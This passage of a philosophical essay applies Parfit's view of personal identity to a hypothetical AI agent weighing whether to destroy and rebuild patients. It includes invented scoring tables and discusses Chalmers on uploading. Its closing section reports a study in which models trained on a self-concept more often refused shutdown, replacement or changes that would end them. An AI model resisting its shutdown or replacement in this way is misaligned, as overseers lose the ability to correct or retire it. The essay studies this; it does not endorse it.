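Parfit's support for using coercion to prevent great imprudence comes closer to permitting the agent to force the machine on someone. A healthy patient who refuses the machine isn't being imprudent, since she can go on living without it. If she is dying, though, the agent will see her refusal as like refusing a cure. But it is especially hard for others to know she is mistaken when her supposed mistake is rejecting a philosophical theory. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional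 philosophers in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that teletransportation is survival and 31 per cent the view that it is death. Even among those who favoured a psychological account of identity, 22 per cent thought it was death. That is too much disagreement to justify forcing the machine on anyone.

Parfit thought reductionism gives some support to utilitarianism, but he never held that only welfare counts. The last premise is a prediction about a machine and the people who run it, so the agent can't derive it from philosophy.

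### A worked case

Suppose the rebuilding has a 5 per cent chance of failing completely. If it succeeds, the Replica will have forty good years ahead but will lack 20 per cent of the patient's direct psychological connections, including most of her memories of her twenties and her ability to speak French. These figures are invented.

We can score each outcome in years of life that the patient has reason to care about as her own, using three agents with different views:

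- One values identity and uses the Wide Psychological Criterion, so it counts a single Replica as the patient.
- One values Relation R with any cause, and gives half the weight to continuity and half to connectedness. Losing 20 per cent of the connections reduces the value of each year to ½ + (½ × 0.8) = 0.9.
- One thinks that special concern requires the same brain.

The machine is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 40 = 34.2 years to the agent that values R. These scores don't account for the ordinary weakening of psychological connections over a long life.

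| What happens to the patient | Values identity | Values R with any cause | Requires the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is healthy and keeps her body | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| She is dying and keeps her body | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The imperfect machine destroys and rebuilds her | 38 | 34.2 | 0 |
| A perfect machine destroys and rebuilds her | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A perfect machine makes two Replicas | 0 | About 40 through each | 0 |
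| The machine stores her scan and nobody uses it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that valued identity but used the Physical Criterion would agree with the last column in every row.

If the patient is healthy, the agent that values R should leave her alone, because she would lose 5.8 years by using the imperfect machine. Even a perfect machine would only match what she already has, so Parfit's view gives the agent no reason to rebuild healthy people unless the machine also gives them something else, such as a younger body. If she is dying, the agent should want to offer her the machine, because she would gain more than 33 years.

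Doubt about the theory affects the two patients very differently. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that R is what matters, and otherwise thinks that the brain is. Even a perfect machine is then worth 36 years, so a healthy patient would lose four expected years by using it, solely because of the agent's doubt. For the dying patient, even the imperfect machine is worth more than her remaining year if the agent has more than about 3 per cent confidence in R. Philosophers disagree about whether we should average over theories in this way. But the example suggests that someone who doesn't believe Parfit could sensibly use the machine when she is dying, and that someone who does could sensibly refuse it while she is well.

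The weight of 0.9 also simplifies Parfit's view. Parfit considered the idea that half the usual connections would make survival half as good, and called it "too crude". He thought the value of someone's relation to a future person also depends on whether they regard that person's features as good or bad. If hypnosis removed his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched life, there would be much less connectedness, but he would be better off. In another example, only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner give a man's life meaning. He is about to fuse with a Conservative who hates Wagner, and becoming the resulting tone-deaf floating voter may be nearly as bad for him as death.

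So if the patient has always hated her temper, a rebuild that removed it might be worth more to her than an exact copy. But Parfit meant features that the person herself considers good or bad. An agent that improved her mind by its own standards would not be applying his account, even if it were sure she would thank it afterwards.

### Where the view forbids more than the agent might expect

Relation R holds between a person and someone in the future who has thoughts and experiences. A stored scan has neither, so Parfit's view does not imply that a person survives as long as her pattern does. If the agent destroys the patient's body and nobody ever builds the Replica, the agent has killed her, however many copies of her scan it keeps.

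Parfit rejected a similar confusion when he discussed Williams's many copies of Mary Smith. We could call them tokens of one *person-type*, as the printed copies of a novel are tokens of one work. In one sense of the word, a type is an abstract entity, like a number, so a person-type would survive even the destruction of the universe. Parfit thought we could not possibly regard ourselves as abstract entities. A person-type can't love anyone, and if its survival were enough, no murder would deprive its victim of a future.

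The chance of rebuilding therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the agent can only store a healthy patient's scan, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will later make a perfect Replica. The scan is then worth 12 expected years to her, and she gives up 40. On Parfit's view, a longer delay does not in itself weaken R, but it leaves more time for the company holding the record to go bankrupt or for a new government to ban the machine.

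An agent holding this view would also count losses that an agent with an all-or-nothing view of identity would ignore. If the machine lost 49 per cent of the patient's connections, the agent that values identity would still give the machine 38 years, because enough connections would remain for strong connectedness. The agent that values R would give it only 28.7 years. The hospital could truthfully tell the family that the patient had survived, even though she had lost much of what she cared about.

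An old copy is also a poor substitute. Someone who died ten years after their last scan would lose ten years of memories and changes, while daily scans would limit the loss to less than a day. The agent can't excuse killing the patient by pointing to a Replica who has lived elsewhere for decades, since the two would have become psychologically very different.

### Where it permits more

Now suppose the machine makes the Replica first, and the agent waits an hour before destroying the original body. During that hour the patient changes her mind and begs the agent to stop. On Parfit's account of what matters, her situation is much like that of the dying man in the Branch-Line Case. The Replica's survival gives her almost everything that matters in her own survival, and she will lose little more than an hour's memories and her latest decision.

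Most people would call this murder. An agent that considered only how much of Relation R would be lost could not explain why this is so much worse than starting the machine an hour earlier with her consent. The obvious explanation is that she is now refusing. If the agent gives her refusal no weight, its belief in Relation R won't stop it from starting the machine.

The Extreme Claim, that reductionism leaves nobody with any reason for special concern about their own future, permits even more. If it is true, even an ordinary death with no Replica takes away nothing the patient had a special reason to want. Her death is still bad in the way a stranger's would be, because the world loses forty good years. But an agent that also believes only welfare counts could make up for those years by creating somebody else, without scanning her, and should prefer a replacement who would be slightly happier.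 The Extreme Claim gives her pattern no special importance, so an agent can't use it to argue that copying the pattern is what makes killing her acceptable.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a similar tension in the hope of living on through technology. People who defend uploading appeal to the view that identity is just a matter of certain patterns, but the essay argues that their reason for wanting to survive makes sense only if identity is a further fact. If so, an agent that offered the machine as a great benefit would have the same problem, because the theory that makes the machine safe would also make survival less worth having. The essay attributes to Parfit the claim that survival matters only if there is a further fact, but he thought one could defensibly accept or reject that claim.

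### Rebuilding the patient in a computer

An AI agent might prefer to rebuild the patient's mind as a computer program, which would be easier to store and repair than a new human brain. Chalmers describes one way to do this, which he calls *destructive uploading*. Technicians freeze the brain, slice it into layers, record the neurons and their connections in each layer, and load the results into a program that simulates how neurons behave. He splits the question of whether he would survive this into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be him.

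The agent can treat the question about identity as empty, but not the question about consciousness, which Parfit never regarded as merely verbal. If the upload is not conscious, it has no experiences for the patient to look forward to, however well it imitates her. The agent therefore needs the premise that the upload would be conscious, which the argument about the original machine did not require. If the agent is 70 per cent confident in that premise, the 34.2 years fall to about 24.

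To argue that an upload would be conscious, Chalmers imagines a slower method in which tiny devices replace a person's neurons one at a time. Each device responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person behaves normally throughout. If consciousness disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have removed it. If it faded gradually, the person would at some point have lost much of their experience, perhaps all their colour vision, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would remain. He assumes that a device can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, but grants that this could turn out to be false.

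Chalmers gives two arguments about whether uploading preserves identity, and they lead to opposite conclusions. In the first, technicians upload a man called Dave without harming him. It is natural to say that Dave is still the man with the brain and that the upload, DigiDave, is someone else. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. In the second, technicians replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month for a hundred months. It is natural to say that Dave survives each step, and so survives them all. If he can survive this over years, he can presumably survive it over hours or seconds, and it is then hard to see why replacing the whole brain at once should kill him.

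Chalmers thinks that an optimist about uploading should answer the first argument by treating the nondestructive upload as a case of division, as Parfit would. A pessimist should answer the second by saying that the intermediate stages are what preserve Dave's identity. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that he would survive gradual uploading.

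An agent that values Relation R has no reason of its own to prefer replacing a patient's brain gradually over destroying her body and rebuilding its pattern, if both produce the same mind. It still has a good reason to offer gradual replacement, because the patient or the agent may be wrong about R. Gradual replacement would satisfy some people who think the traveller dies in the teletransporter, although those who require living brain tissue would object to both methods.

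Chalmers also considers *reconstructive uploading*, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds someone from whatever records remain, such as brain scans, genetic material, videos, writings and other people's testimony. An agent that accepts any cause of R can't dismiss this just because the cause is unusual, but it has to ask how much of R the records would preserve. If only a man's letters and home videos remained, the AI would have to guess most of what he remembered, and even correct guesses would not be quasi-memories. Keeping only those records would therefore fall far short of preserving what matters in his survival.

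### How AI systems treat their own copies

An AI agent might find the teletransporter less strange than we do. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, which makes it hard to establish legally which one did something. Even an ordinary chatbot conversation may run on computers in several cities. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that a chatbot character therefore lacks the psychological continuity it seems to have. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply with Parfit's account of continuity. They argue that if a second doctor took over from the first with exactly the same memories and dispositions, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous, and that two running copies of one language model are alike in this way. They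 also argue that a character exists in the exchange between user and model, so it can persist even when different models take turns.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, go further than Parfit. They define a *functional self* by its present memories, beliefs and goals and the roles these play, whatever caused them. A biological or an artificial system could have such a self, and two systems could have the same one. But Yoshizawa and Kanai treat each system as a separate candidate for having its own welfare. So even if the patient's self continues in a Replica, the agent can't conclude from this that destroying her harmed nobody.

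In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, an October study, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how a model's idea of itself affects its choices. They trained five open-weight models to use "I" for one of five things: the model's weights (its trained parameters), its current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. For each meaning, they wrote 1,200 short dialogues specifying what "I" referred to and when it would end, and removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. They then gave the models imaginary decisions about their own futures and usually sampled 64 answers to each.

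The trained models became more likely to refuse changes that would end whatever they had learned to call themselves. The increase was 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Hao and Ho also asked whether an identical system running elsewhere "is you", and whether the model would approve being shut down and replaced, either by that system or by an unrelated one. Another scenario offered to make a copy that would bring no practical benefit. The averages over the five models were:

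| What "I" refers to | Says the identical system is itself | Approves replacement by the identical system | Approves replacement by an unrelated system | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

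Models trained to identify with their weights usually accepted deletion if the same weights would continue elsewhere. These scenarios don't seem to test Parfit's conclusion that identity is not what matters, though Hao and Ho describe them as an empirical test of it. The models had been taught that anything with the same weights *is* them, and someone who thinks that only identity matters would also agree to be replaced by themselves. A better test would need models that deny being the copy but still regard its future as about as good as their own. The models that identified with their running process always denied being the copy and nearly always refused to be replaced by it. The untrained models almost always denied being the copy too, but they approved an unrelated replacement more often than an identical one, so they showed no sign of valuing psychological continuity either.

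The study has other limits. The models chose between options in imaginary scenarios, Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and one of the untrained models declined to answer most questions about its own deployment. More importantly, the results concern models' attitudes to their own continuation, not their attitudes to human bodies. A model that readily accepts its own replacement might still think that destroying a person is murder, or wrongly assume that people should feel as it does.

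A search of arXiv found no test of how language models judge destroying and replicating people. Researchers could build one from the worked case by varying one detail at a time, such as whether the patient consents, whether she is dying, how much of her mind the machine loses and whether anyone will ever use the scan. A model that treated a person as just a pattern would approve of destroying her and storing the scan forever without using it, which would be killing her on Parfit's view. A model that mistook a claim about her interests for permission would start the machine even after she refused.
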